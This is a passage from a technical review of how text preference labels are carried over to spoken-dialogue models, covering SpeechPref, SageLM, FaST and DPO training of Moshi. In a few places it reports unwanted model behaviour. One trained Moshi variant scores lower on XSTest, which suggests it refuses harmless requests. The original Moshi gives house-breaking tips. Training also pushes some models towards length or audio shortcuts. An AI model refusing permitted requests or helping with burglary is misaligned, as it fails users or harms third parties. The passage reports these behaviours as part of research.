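OLMo's best variant cut its long base answers by more than half, while Falcon's best variant slightly lengthened answers that were already short. Falcon's base figure has a margin of about ten words, so the increase may not be real, but shortening cannot explain why listeners preferred Falcon's new answers. Falcon's text also became much easier to read, while OLMo's did not. *Listenability of Synthetic Speech* (2026) points out that what helps a reader does not necessarily help a listener, so reading ease is an imperfect guide too.

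The annotators' reasons reveal some qualities that the measures don't capture. When they preferred Falcon's combined variant to the prompted version, a better follow-up question was a factor in 37% of cases, a more conversational tone in 28% and greater brevity in 26%. The prompted version won some comparisons by being more comprehensive. For example, both versions gave nearly the same answer when asked who maintains a Japanese expressway, but annotators preferred the prompted version, which offered more information.

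The trained model overdid this habit. When a user wanted help avoiding credit card debt, it asked whether the user would like to hear some tips but gave none. GPT-4 with the same prompt listed three, and the listener preferred its answer. Among the cases where GPT-4 beat the trained Falcon, its answer was more comprehensive in 52%, better informed or more relevant in 44%, and the only one to address the request properly in 32%. Listeners do care about content when the answers differ in it, but there was little such difference to observe in the survey, where GPT-4's scores were near perfect.

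### English listeners' labels in Japanese

Later work has transferred native labels too. In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes in speech and writes an answer for a synthesiser to read. They adopted Cho and colleagues' definition of suitable text as concise, conversational and free of anything a voice cannot pronounce. Adapting written text for speech takes more changes in Japanese than in English, because natural spoken Japanese needs polite verb forms and sentence-ending particles that signal the speaker's intent.

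Zhao and colleagues train partly on SpeechPref translated into Japanese. The labels came from people who heard the English answers, which differ from the translations in rhythm, length and politeness. They don't report having Japanese listeners relabel the translations. A preference for the answer without a bullet list probably still holds after translation, but a preference for the friendlier tone is less likely to.

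For the rest of the data, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and gpt-oss-120B scored their text from 0 to 100 for suitability as speech. It served as a *transcript judge*, a language model that judges speech by reading its transcript. The researchers dropped instruction prompts whose best answer scored below 90. They then kept a rejected answer only if 1.5 times its score was still below the best answer's score, so a best answer scoring 90 could be paired only with a rejected answer below 60. These margins measure only the judge's confidence from reading the text, since it cannot hear whether a sentence sounds awkward.

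To test the result, the team built SpokenElyza from a Japanese set of 100 tasks. They kept 36 that made sense in conversation, had gpt-oss-120B rewrite the model answers for speech, and discarded two that were still too long. One native speaker listened to the remaining 34 and corrected them. Another language model then scored each system's answers from 1 to 5. An answer with a serious factual error scores 1, an accurate answer in written style 3, and an accurate one in natural spoken style at least 4. A seriously wrong answer therefore scores below an accurate one even if it sounds more natural, whereas an overall preference label could favor the wrong answer.

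The untrained model scored 2.91. A prompt asking for spoken style cut its average answer from 326 words to 66 but raised the score only to 2.94, and preference training without the prompt raised it to 2.97. Combining the two raised it to 3.44 with answers averaging 78 words, so the best version was not the shortest, as with Falcon. On the original written test, training lowered the score from 3.97 to 3.78. The gain on SpokenElyza is large for one round of training, but it is based on 34 items and nobody listened to the trained model's answers, so it shows that the answers better match a written description of good speech.

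### Labels built into the pairs

In September 2026, Thonet and colleagues labelled preference pairs without judges. Their rules for text suitable for speech exclude the symbols, abbreviations and compact numbers mentioned earlier. In each pair, the version that follows the rules is automatically preferred over the one that breaks them. They made 262 pairs for a coffee-shop assistant and 300 for recipes.

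FaST fits the weighted sum of 40 attributes described earlier, has the model write several answers to each prompt, and fine-tunes it on the answers with the highest sums. In a listening test, 14 people heard answers to 20 coffee-shop questions, all spoken in the same voice, and rated them from 0 to 100. FaST's answers averaged 68.3, compared with 55.9 for DPO and 51.4 for prompting. Listeners were asked to judge how natural and clear each answer sounded and to ignore whether it was correct. This separates the two qualities that SpeechPref mixes, but the test doesn't check the content of the answers.

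One sample output shows the drawback. When asked the price of a slice of banana bread listed at $3.45, the model trained with FaST replied "three point forty-five dollars". Thonet and colleagues measured helpfulness separately, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but for the coffee shop they told it not to penalise factual errors, so a garbled price could pass both tests.

The constructed labels also unintentionally trained the model to favor longer answers. "Three dollars and forty-five cents" is longer than "$3.45", so the preferred version of a pair was usually the longer one, and the fitted weights on conciseness came out negative. Coffee-shop answers grew from an average of 186 characters to about 435. Listeners in the survey by Cho and colleagues had complained of the opposite fault. Because FaST's weights are visible, the researchers could set the one on conciseness to zero, which reduced the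 average to 336 characters without lowering the score for fitness for speech. A conventional reward model has no separate conciseness weight to adjust. One method that used such a model, trained on the same pairs, produced answers of more than 1,300 characters.

### Rewriting both answers before voicing them

As a compromise, a developer with many text labels might rewrite both answers for the ear, synthesise the rewritten versions and keep the original label. The lightest form of rewriting only spells things out. When Thonet and colleagues ran the PolyNorm tool over ordinary coffee-shop answers, the score for fitness for speech rose from 3.84 to 4.92 out of 5 and helpfulness stayed at 4.72. The extra step doubled the time per answer, which is a drawback in live conversation but hardly matters when preparing a dataset. This kind of rewriting should leave most labels unchanged, but it doesn't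 shorten the answers.

Heavier rewriting changes the content. In *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) let one model reason at length in writing and trained a second to turn the reasoning into a short spoken answer. With GPT-4o mini as the reasoner, answers to school mathematics problems shrank from 175 words to 44 with no real loss of accuracy. On SciBench, a set of university science problems, they shrank from 291 words to 79 and accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.3%. Asking GPT-4o mini to answer directly in a spoken style lowered accuracy to 34.5%. Rewriting a finished answer is therefore safer than asking for a spoken one directly, but even careful rewriting made a few right answers wrong or incomplete.

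Listeners may not notice when a model's answers become less accurate. In the same study, a smaller model fine-tuned to answer directly in spoken style solved 22% of the SciBench problems, compared with 51% when it reasoned in writing. On a sample of 20 problems, people who heard both versions gave them almost identical marks for overall quality, 4.10 and 4.08 out of 5. These raters were following instructions that asked about clarity and suitability for speech but did not mention correctness. A developer who replaced readers' labels with ratings like these would lose most of the information about which answer was right.

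Even an accurate rewrite can invalidate a label by removing the difference it was based on. If a rewriter shortens the first section's two kettle answers to two sentences each, it may drop A's table and steam warning. The two recordings would then be nearly identical, but A would still be labelled as better. Training on that pair would teach the model to favour whatever small difference remains.

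Some rewriting instructions would deliberately remove the faults that led readers to reject an answer. *MOSS-Speech* (2025), which describes a model that works directly from speech to speech, includes a prompt for adapting written answers, with instructions to correct wrong or irrelevant content and make unsafe content appropriate. These changes are sensible when the aim is a single good answer to imitate, but the rejected answer in a preference pair has to keep its faults. If a reader rejected it for a false date and the rewriter supplies the true one, the label now penalises a correct answer.

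A related loss can affect safety labels. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared the protective content in chatbots' text and voice answers. Claude's typical answer fell from 217 words in its text interface to 76 by voice, and Gemini's and Grok's answers were about one-ninth as long by voice. Gemini's answers through its programming interface were as short as its voice answers, but one protective element appeared in all 30 of them and in only 25 of the 30 voice answers. The voice answers were generated separately, not rewritten from text, so these figures do not give an error rate for rewriting. They do suggest that a spoken answer can lose a warning even when it is no shorter than the written one.

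*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase both answers in 200 text preference pairs, with instructions to change the wording but keep all key information. A second model flagged 9 of the 400 paraphrases as possibly changing the meaning, so at most 4.5% of the pairs contained a flagged paraphrase. That is a rough lower bound for rewriting text as speech, which also requires shortening and reorganising the answers and so would probably change the meaning more often.

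More careful instructions can protect particular facts. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, calls for spoken turns of two to four sentences but exempts confirmation codes and other details users need to write down. A rewriter could similarly preserve warnings, or whatever the original reader gave as the reason for the choice. But most preference datasets record no reason, so the rewriter can't know which sentence decided the label. The more it changes the two answers to suit listeners, the stronger the case for having someone compare them again.

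## A text preference dataset read aloud by synthetic voices

The simplest way to transfer a label is to leave both answers as they are and have a synthesiser read them out. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *SageLM*. They voiced a public collection of scored text answers to create SpeechFeedback, then used it to train a judge called SageLM. The judge takes a written request and two recorded answers, and for each of five qualities it picks the better answer or marks them as tied. Four of the qualities are semantic and concern what an answer says: truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The fifth is acoustic and concerns how the answer sounds, for example whether the voice is cheerful when the user asked for a cheerful one.

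### Scores that GPT-4 gave to written answers

The semantic labels come from *UltraFeedback* by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023). They gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and collected answers to each instruction from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on the same four semantic attributes, giving its reasons. Because each attribute has its own score, an answer can score higher than another on truthfulness but lower on helpfulness.

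Even when reading the text, people only partly agreed with these judgments. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, and allowed ties. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students agreed with one another slightly less often, on 55% to 58% of pairs. GPT-4 matched their majority vote 68.6% of the time. Its judgments are therefore about as good as another reader's, but readers would dispute many of them even before the text is turned into speech.

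Cui and colleagues also warn that AI feedback can favour certain lengths and styles. UltraFeedback's answers average 305 tokens, or roughly 230 words, the longest average of any dataset in their comparison. At 158 words a minute, the speed of the main voice in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, an average answer would take about a minute and a half to hear.

### Filters before and after voicing

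Ge and colleagues removed unsuitable material in several steps. An appendix to the preprint, by Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives the details.

| When | Filter | Protects against | Leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before voicing | A language model rejects mathematics and code | Formulas and markup that a voice cannot read sensibly | Lists, headings and dense prose in other answers |
| Before voicing | A language detector rejects multilingual prompts | Synthesisers stumbling when the language changes | Written style within a single language |
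| Before voicing | Punctuation replaces line breaks and other special characters | Sentences running together | Scores that may have rewarded the lost layout |
| After voicing | A limit on word errors | Garbled or incomplete clips | Poor tone, emphasis or pacing |
| After voicing | A minimum length of 0.2 seconds | Failed synthesis | Anything longer, including clips cut off midway if they pass the word check |
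| After voicing | A cap of 4,096 tokens for text and speech together | Inputs too long for the judge | Wordy answers that fit under the cap |

For the word check, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed each clip. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the original. Ge and colleagues discarded a clip if its error rate exceeded this limit:

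$$\theta(l) = \begin{cases} 0.2 & \text{if } l < 400 \\ 0.6 - l/1000 & \text{if } 400 \le l < 600 \\ 0 & \text{if } l \ge 600 \end{cases}$$

Here $l$ is the number of words in the transcript. The limit is 10% at 500 words, and from 600 words a single error rejects the clip. Few recordings of nearly four minutes will produce a perfect transcript, so the rule removes almost all very long answers. It is lenient for short answers, since a 100-word clip can contain 20 errors and still be kept.

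The error rate also ignores how much each word matters. In one transcript in the appendix, an answer recommends exercise because it releases endorphins "which make you feel bad". Either the synthetic voice or Whisper got the last word wrong, which reversed the meaning but barely changed the error rate. Broukhim and colleagues avoided this problem by listening to all 200 of their clips, which would be impractical for a dataset this large.

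Together, the limits seem to have removed most long answers. Pairs with more than 70 seconds of audio in total are so rare in the test set that Ge and colleagues left them out of one analysis. At 158 words a minute, a 70-second pair averages fewer than 100 words per answer, well under half the UltraFeedback average. The filters had technical purposes, but they probably also removed many labels that listeners would have reversed, because a long answer is tiring to hear but easy to skim in text. For the same reason, results on SpeechFeedback are a poor guide to what happens when a developer converts long answers to speech.

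The remaining text was still written for readers, and its scores are the ones GPT-4 gave to the original layout. GPT-4's comments explaining the scores were also based on that layout. Ge and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rewrite these comments on single answers as comparisons, and they trained SageLM to produce the comparisons along with its verdicts. They did so because a version trained by reinforcement learning without such reasons contradicted its own score in 39 of 100 sampled explanations. But if GPT-4 praised an answer's clear headings, SageLM would learn to give that reason for a recording that has no headings.

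In the last step, Ge and colleagues turned the scores into labels by choosing the answer with the higher score on each attribute, so a pair scored 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair scored 4 and 3. Zhao and colleagues kept only pairs with a wide gap between their 100-point scores, but Ge and colleagues do not report filtering their pairs this way.

### Whether both answers have the same voice

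Ge and colleagues used six open-source TTS systems and a commercial one. Neither version of their paper states whether the same system read both answers in a pair. If the voices differed, a listener's liking for one of them could strongly affect which answer they prefer.

Whether the two answers share a voice matters less for training the judge. GPT-4 chose the winner before Ge and colleagues assigned the voices, so if they assigned them at random, the voice gives no clue to the label. If both answers have the same voice, the judge has no difference in voice to learn from. In both cases, training rewards the judge for ignoring the voice and attending to the words. This is useful for judging content, but listeners attend to the voice as well.

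Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) specify the voices in *SDiaReward*. To train a judge to prefer spoken style, they rewrote written-style dialogues with fillers and sentence fragments, then synthesised both versions with identical settings so that audio quality could not decide the label. They also confirmed by hand that the rewritten text made the synthesiser produce more realistic pauses and breaths. So even with identical settings, the two versions differed in delivery and in how well the voice suited the text.

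### Training on words, then on voices

Ge and colleagues trained the judge in two stages. The first used 316,544 semantic examples, each a verdict on one attribute. If every pair has all four verdicts, there are about 79,000 pairs. The second stage added 4,270 acoustic examples, about 1.3% of the total, and still included semantic data.

The acoustic labels came from the synthesiser's settings and were not transferred from text. The researchers wrote requests for a particular emotion, a male or female voice, or a cartoon character such as Garfield, then synthesised some clips that followed the request and others that did not. They give the odds of a pair containing two compliant clips, one of each, or two non-compliant clips as 8:1:1. The first two numbers are probably the wrong way round, since the researchers describe the usual pair as one of each.

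The results for each stage come from a 3-billion-parameter version of the judge. The model that Ge and colleagues call SageLM has 7 billion parameters and similar final scores. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of verdicts that match the label exactly. Agreement also gives half credit when only the verdict or only the label is a tie.

| 3-billion-parameter judge | Semantic accuracy | Semantic agreement | Acoustic accuracy | Acoustic agreement |
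|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5 | 54.5 | 37.8 | 51.7 |
| After semantic training | 70.6 | 82.0 | 30.0 | 57.9 |
| After both stages | 69.9 | 81.9 | 93.4 | 96.6 |

Semantic training nearly doubled accuracy on content and reduced accuracy on voice by almost eight points. Yet the agreement score for voice rose by six. The two scores can move in opposite directions because of the half credits. If $A$ is accuracy and $G$ is agreement, the share of verdicts that earned half credit is

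$$h = 2(G - A)$$

and the share that earned nothing is $1 - A - h$. Before training, 27.8% of the acoustic verdicts earned half credit and 34.4% earned nothing. After semantic training, 55.8% earned half credit and 14.2% earned nothing. The judge was making fewer outright errors and fewer correct choices, most likely because it was calling far more ties.

A simple comparison supports this explanation. If 80% of the acoustic test pairs have a clear winner, a judge that always answered "tie" would score 20% on accuracy and 60% on agreement, not far from the actual 30.0% and 57.9%. A model that had learned from 316,544 examples that the voice makes no difference would likely answer "tie" often. Some of the change may instead come from formatting, since untrained models sometimes give answers in an unusable format and semantic training would have corrected that. Either way, a developer who looked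 only at the agreement score would have thought the judge had become better at judging voices.

Adding the small acoustic set more than reversed the loss and lowered semantic accuracy by less than a point. The acoustic test is fairly easy, however. Its clips were made the same way as the training clips, and the judge only has to notice whether a voice is, say, happy as requested or sad. A score of 93.4% does not show that the judge could choose the warmer or better paced of two ordinary readings. Later acoustic judges cover more qualities and settings. In *UniSRM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise SageLM for handling only single-turn dialogue.

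### Comparison with a judge that reads transcripts

The usual alternative is a transcript judge, which Ge and colleagues built by having Whisper transcribe the recordings and GPT-4o compare the transcripts. On the 728 semantic test verdicts, the full-size SageLM scored 71.3% on accuracy and 82.8% on agreement, against 61.3% and 75.4% for the transcript judge. By the formulas above, SageLM earned no credit on 5.8% of verdicts and the transcript judge on 10.6%, and the rest of their errors involved ties.

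SageLM's lead on this test probably has little to do with hearing the answers. Ge and colleagues had trained it on hundreds of thousands of labels made in the same way as the test labels, whereas GPT-4o had only a prompt. Whisper's mistakes can't explain much of the gap either, because the word check had already removed the clips that Whisper transcribed badly. A fairer comparison would use a text model trained on the same labels and given the transcripts, but Ge and colleagues do not report one. Their closest result is for Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model not trained on these labels, which averaged 38.7% accuracy from the recordings and 32.8% from transcripts. Both figures are close to chance for three possible verdicts, so they are only weak evidence that listening directly helps.

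The gap was wider on unfiltered recordings. Ge and colleagues compared spoken answers from two speech models, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, to requests from AlpacaEval, a public test set. SageLM had 88.0% agreement with people and 81.0% accuracy, versus 69.3% and 53.8% for the transcript judge. The researchers do not give the number of comparisons, but all four percentages fit 158 judgments. If that was the number, SageLM earned no credit on 8 and the transcript judge on 24.

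Whisper's mistakes did matter here, because it badly garbled Kimi-Audio's answers. The main text attributes this to their speed and prosody, and the appendix to a hoarse voice. In a transcript of some advice on stress, Kimi-Audio appears to recommend a "self-care bake" and urge the listener to "focus on the most unrun". GPT-4o read the garbled transcript and favoured Qwen2.5-Omni, while people and SageLM understood what Kimi-Audio had said. SageLM therefore had an advantage in this test because it could make out the words. A judge that reads only transcripts cannot hear hoarseness, but it may still score a hoarse speaker lower because it mistakes the recogniser's errors for the speaker's.

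The test covers only one pair of systems, and Ge and colleagues do not report how often people preferred each. If people nearly always preferred Kimi-Audio, a judge that always chose Kimi-Audio would also have scored well.

SageLM has weaknesses that these averages don't show. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, about 15% of its semantic verdicts changed, compared with 4% of its acoustic ones. It also processes only the first 60 seconds of each recording, so an answer that makes its point in a minute and then rambles for another gets no penalty for the rambling, although a listener would have to sit through it.

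### Whether listeners would give the same verdict

A judge can score well on SpeechFeedback without predicting listeners' preferences, because GPT-4's scores of written text supplied both the training labels and the original test labels. A system that recovered every word from the recordings and applied GPT-4's standards for text perfectly would score close to 100%. In the notation of the first section, such a judge has learned the sign of $D_{\text{read}}$ from sound. Testing whether it has also learned the sign of $D_{\text{new}}$ requires native labels.

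The arithmetic is easy to follow if ties are left aside. Suppose the judge matches the text verdict with probability $a$, and the text verdict matches the listeners' choice with probability $t$. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge agrees with listeners with probability

$$at + (1-a)(1-t)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $t = 0.9$, the judge would agree with listeners 82% of the time. Broukhim and colleagues' readers and listeners picked the same winner on 53% of prompts, and with $t = 0.53$ and the same $a$, the judge's agreement with listeners falls to about 52%. This second figure is pessimistic, because some of the reversals in their experiment came from rater noise. But even a judge with $a = 1$ would agree with listeners only at rate $t$, and a better score on transferred labels can't raise $t$.

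Ge and colleagues state that people manually checked that all the test labels matched human preferences. They don't say whether those people listened to the recordings or read the text, or what happened to labels that failed. If the checkers listened, the share of labels they reversed would be the flip rate that a developer would want to know. If Ge and colleagues then dropped the failed labels, SageLM's test scores would overstate how well it does on an ordinary pair.

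Some human ratings of speech are made without listening to it. In *WavAlign* (2026), raters judged the meaning of spoken answers from transcripts alone and their sound from the audio alone. This keeps a pleasant voice from raising the content score, but it makes that score a reader's judgment rather than a listener's. If SageLM's checkers worked the same way, they would have confirmed the text labels without testing whether those labels hold for speech.

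The comparison of Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni is better evidence. People understood answers that Whisper had garbled, so they presumably heard the recordings. SageLM's 88% agreement with them suggests that what it learned from text verdicts carries over to some judgments of speech. How far depends on what the raters had to judge, and Ge and colleagues don't give their instructions. Raters may well agree with a text judge about which answer is more truthful, but perhaps not about which assistant they would rather talk to. The answers also came from models designed to speak, whereas SpeechFeedback's came from models that were writing. The result supports using SageLM to compare speech models on content, but it doesn't show how many SpeechFeedback labels a listener would reverse.

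### Plausible endings as labels

A transferred label is safer when what it records doesn't depend on the medium. In *Slamming*, Maimon, Elmakies and Adi (2025) used such a label to train a small speech model on a single graphics processor in one day. Their text came from SWAG, a collection of sentences that each have several possible continuations, only one of which makes sense. They used the opening sentence as the prompt, the sensible continuation as the preferred response, and a randomly chosen wrong one as the rejected response. For instance, after a man picks up a guitar, "he begins to play" would be preferred to "he pours it into a bowl", which makes no sense whether it is read or heard.

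Maimon and colleagues applied their main filter before synthesising any speech and removed samples with repetitive wording, so these never had to be synthesised. They then used Kokoro, which Broukhim and colleagues also used, to read out about 47,000 pairs in four voices, two male and two female, with British and American accents. They do not state whether one voice read both endings of a pair, but the model could learn little from any difference between voices because it represents speech as a sequence of units that mostly discard the speaker's identity.

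The researchers spent the last 30 minutes of the 24 hours on DPO and the rest on ordinary training. They also tried the same recipe with roughly ten times the computing power. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the correct recording, where guessing would give 50%. Perplexity measures how poorly a text model predicts a transcript of the generated speech, so lower is better. The last row shows how often pairs of words recur.

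| Measure | One day, no DPO | One day, with DPO | More computing, no DPO | More computing, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentence | 56.5 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| Right story ending | 55.6 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| Ending on the right topic | 78.0 | 82.0 | 80.7 | 84.2 |
| Perplexity | 88.3 | 62.8 | 67.3 | 46.6 |
| Repetition | 3.47 | 3.88 | 3.25 | 3.75 |

The gains are much larger than the variation between repeated one-day runs, which was about half a point on the first three measures. It makes sense that these labels helped, since two of the tests require the model to recognise a suitable ending, which it learned to do from SWAG. Longer DPO brought no further improvement and sometimes made the model worse, because it left less time for ordinary training.

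None of these tests measures how the speech sounds. Perplexity is computed from transcripts, and Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test acoustic or prosodic ability. A label about plausible endings does not reward better delivery, just as semantic training did not reward SageLM for attending to the voice.

In early trials, DPO also made the model fall into repeated patterns, even as it gave its outputs higher probability. DPO is known to cause this problem in text models too, so the transferred labels probably didn't cause it. Maimon and colleagues reduced the repetition with a penalty of 1.1, which makes units the model has already produced less likely to come up again. The models trained with DPO still repeated word pairs slightly more often than those trained without it. Some of the drop in perplexity may come from this repetition, which can make a transcript more predictable.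 However, the researchers tried to keep repetition similar across the models they compared.

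## Preferences made from transcripts and voiced for a live dialogue model

SpeechFeedback and the SWAG pairs started as written text, but Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) started from speech in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*. They transcribed people's conversations with a voice model, had a language model judge and correct the transcripts, and turned the corrections back into speech. The replies were therefore conversational from the outset, but the language model still judged their content from transcripts alone.

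### A model that listens while it speaks

The voice model was Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. Most voice assistants wait for the user to finish before they answer. Moshi is *full-duplex*, meaning it processes the user's speech while producing its own, so either can interrupt or talk over the other.

Moshi works in steps of 80 milliseconds. At each step it receives the user's sound, encoded as eight audio tokens, and produces one text token and eight audio tokens of its own. As *RetroThinker* (2026) explains, one network generates the text token, then a second generates the audio tokens. The text token is either part of a word that Moshi is speaking or a padding token, which keeps the text aligned with the sound. While Moshi is silent, its text stream contains only padding. Ten seconds of output contain 125 text tokens, many of them padding, and 1,000 audio tokens.

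### From a conversation to a preference pair

Wu and colleagues put Moshi online for a large group of users and let them talk about anything, asking only that they share no personal information. Whisper transcribed the users' side and recorded the time of each word. The researchers then deleted the users' audio for privacy and kept Moshi's.

The language model Mistral Large 2 scored each of Moshi's replies in the transcripts on seven criteria: helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, following instructions, tone, interrupting the user and failing to respond. A reply with a low score became the rejected half of a pair. If the problem was the content, Mistral Large 2 also wrote the preferred half, either by changing the original as little as possible or by starting again. In an example from its instructions, "There are 17 ounces in a pound" becomes "There are 16 ounces in a pound". It was instructed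 to write short, informal and cheerful replies without brackets, so the replies it wrote contain little written formatting.

The researchers trained a TTS model that can place each word at a chosen moment. They used it to re-voice the users' turns at their original timings and to voice the new replies in Moshi's own voice. This produced 283,740 pairs, some of which shared parts of the same conversation. Without such overlap, there were 154,301. Wu and colleagues do not report having anyone listen to the finished pairs, so the dataset has no known flip rate.

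Synthesising the user's speech again from the transcript makes some transcription errors harmless. Suppose a user asks about sheep and Moshi answers about sheep, but Whisper transcribes the user's word as "ships". The judge will wrongly mark Moshi's reply as irrelevant and write a new one about ships. The synthesiser then voices the user's question with the word "ships", so the new reply is the better answer to the question in the dataset.

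Working from transcripts also removes information that a good reply might depend on. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it loses the speaker's identity and subtle features of delivery. If a user said "great" with a sigh, the judge receives only the word, and Moshi later trains on a synthetic voice saying it.

### Why timing needed labels of its own

A written reply cannot interrupt anyone, so text preference data cannot record that an answer came too early. Timing problems were common with Moshi. Of the 154,301 pairs, 57% had only a timing problem, 20% had only a content problem and 23% had both. Among the pairs with only a timing problem, Moshi failed to answer promptly in 82% and cut the user off in 18%.

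When the model interrupts the user, the rejected response is its reply as it happened. If the content was adequate, the preferred response is the same reply, moved to after the user has finished. When the model stays silent, the silence is the rejected response and an answer from Mistral Large 2 is the preferred one. The transcripts included start and end times, but language models do not always judge timing reliably, so the researchers also used a program to detect interruptions and silences. Unlike most acoustic attributes, such as warmth or boredom in a voice, timing is easy to record in a transcript as numbers.

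Moshi's text stream can also express differences in timing. Delaying a reply by 0.8 seconds adds ten padding tokens before its first word. Two responses can therefore have the same words and differ only in padding, and DPO on such a pair teaches the model to output padding while the user is still talking.

### Text tokens or audio tokens

Wu and colleagues changed the DPO score $h(x,y)$ from the first section in two ways:

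$$h_T(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\Big[\ln \pi_\theta(T_y \mid x, A_y, U_y) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(T_y \mid x, A_y, U_y)\Big]$$

$T_y$ stands for the text tokens of response $y$, $A_y$ for Moshi's audio tokens and $U_y$ for the user's. The model conditions on the audio when it predicts the text, but the preference label acts only on the probability of the text tokens. Dividing by the length $|y|$ keeps a response from getting a more extreme score just because it has more tokens.

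The next table compares this version with others that also trained on the audio tokens. Answer accuracy is the average over three sets of spoken questions. Safety is the average score on ALERT and XSTest, which both test whether the model refuses harmful requests. XSTest also checks that it doesn't refuse harmless ones.

| Training | Answer accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 70.9 |
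| DPO on text tokens | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| DPO on text and audio, as two losses added together | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| DPO on text and audio, as one combined score | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| DPO on text, ordinary next-token training on audio | 34.3 | 78.3 |

When DPO included the audio tokens, the model ended up slightly worse than before any preference training. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because they had improved the content and timing of the preferred replies but not necessarily their sound, which would make the preference labels arbitrary for the voice.

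The synthesiser voiced the rewritten replies, while the rejected ones seem to have kept Moshi's original audio. Any audible difference between them would then nearly always favour the synthesiser, so a model trained on the audio tokens could lower its loss by imitating the synthesiser instead of giving better answers.

*Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) reports a similar problem with another speech model. DPO on all tokens put the model's text and audio out of step with each other, so the team excluded audio tokens from the loss. *WavAlign* offers an explanation that would apply even to labels that were right about the sound. A single label covers a whole reply, so training spreads it over many audio tokens, most of which had little to do with why the reply won. When the *WavAlign* team measured the updates from preference training, most of the update strength went into the text, and the text and audio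 updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The audio tokens mostly received noise, which can damage the voice if there is enough of it.

Wu and colleagues' results fit both explanations. Testing which is right would require pairs in which listeners had chosen the preferred reply for its sound. If DPO on audio tokens still failed with those pairs, the labels would not be the cause.

### Which pairs helped

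Wu and colleagues also trained Moshi on different subsets of the pairs. The last column below gives the replay length, which they use as a sign of how much the model talks. It is the number of words Moshi spoke before producing 20 padding tokens, which amount to 1.6 seconds of silence if they come in a row.

| Pairs used | Number of pairs | Answer accuracy | Safety | Replay length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
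| None | – | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content problems only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Silences only | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| Interruptions and silences | 88,400 | 39.6 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
| All, without overlap | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

The content pairs most closely resemble an ordinary text preference dataset converted to speech. Training on them alone hardly improved accuracy and lowered the average safety score by about three points. The whole drop came from the XSTest score, which fell from 61.8 to 55.4, while the ALERT score stayed at about 80. This would fit a model that had started to refuse harmless requests, but Wu and colleagues do not break the result down. When they talked to this version themselves, it handled silence less well and sometimes made noises. The benchmarks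 could not detect these problems because they were scored from transcripts.

The silence pairs brought most of the improvement. Some gain was likely, because a model that says nothing cannot answer a question correctly. But these pairs also trained the model on content, since a stronger language model had written every preferred answer, and they outnumbered the content pairs by more than two to one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that timing matters more than content.

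The silence pairs also made Moshi talk far more, because they reward only speaking, never stopping. Adding the interruption pairs barely changed this. For the final mix, the researchers kept nearly all the interruption pairs but, judging by the percentages they give, only about 9,000 of the 72,000 silence pairs. Replay length fell to 51.4 with little change in the scores. Raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 2.0, which holds the model closer to its starting point, also cut the replay length to 34.5 and increased safety to 79.3, but lowered accuracy by one point. In live use, the researchers also applied a "padding multiplier" of 2 to the trained model, which presumably makes silence more likely.

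Later work on Moshi ran into the same imbalance. *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study, replaced timing labels with direct measurement. The researchers played Moshi short clips of real human conversations and rewarded it for behaviours such as staying silent while a speaker paused and answering promptly at the end of a turn. With the full set of rewards, Moshi spoke over 42% of natural pauses, down from 53%. When the researchers left out the pause examples, the figure rose to 74%. When they left out the turn-taking examples instead, Moshi became too cautious, and its average delay before answering grew from 0.12 to 0.30 seconds.

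Rewarding timing can also damage what the model says. In *ASPIRin*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning on timing rewards made Moshi talk over more pauses and fall into loops of "you know". They prevented most of the damage by applying the reward only to whether the model speaks or pads, not to which words it chooses. Ohashi and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a transcript judge that scores relevance and naturalness. Without the judge, the rating of Moshi's replies after an interruption fell from 3.58 to 3.05 on a five-point scale. Both teams applied the preference signal only to the text stream, as Wu and colleagues did in their best version.

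### The same pairs with a second voice

Collecting new conversations is expensive, so Wu and colleagues tested whether their preference pairs, which all used one voice, could train a version of Moshi that speaks in a different voice.

| Measure | First voice, before | First voice, after | Second voice, before | Second voice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 36.1 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
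| Safety | 70.9 | 77.8 | 66.2 | 77.2 |
| Replay length | 20.8 | 51.4 | 19.3 | 91.3 |
| Word error rate (%) | 5.70 | 4.89 | 3.78 | 5.88 |

The safety labels transferred well. When a user asked for the best way to break into a house, the original Moshi offered tips, while the trained one refused, which is the better reply in any voice. Safety rose by 11 points with the second voice, which started lower, and by less with the first.

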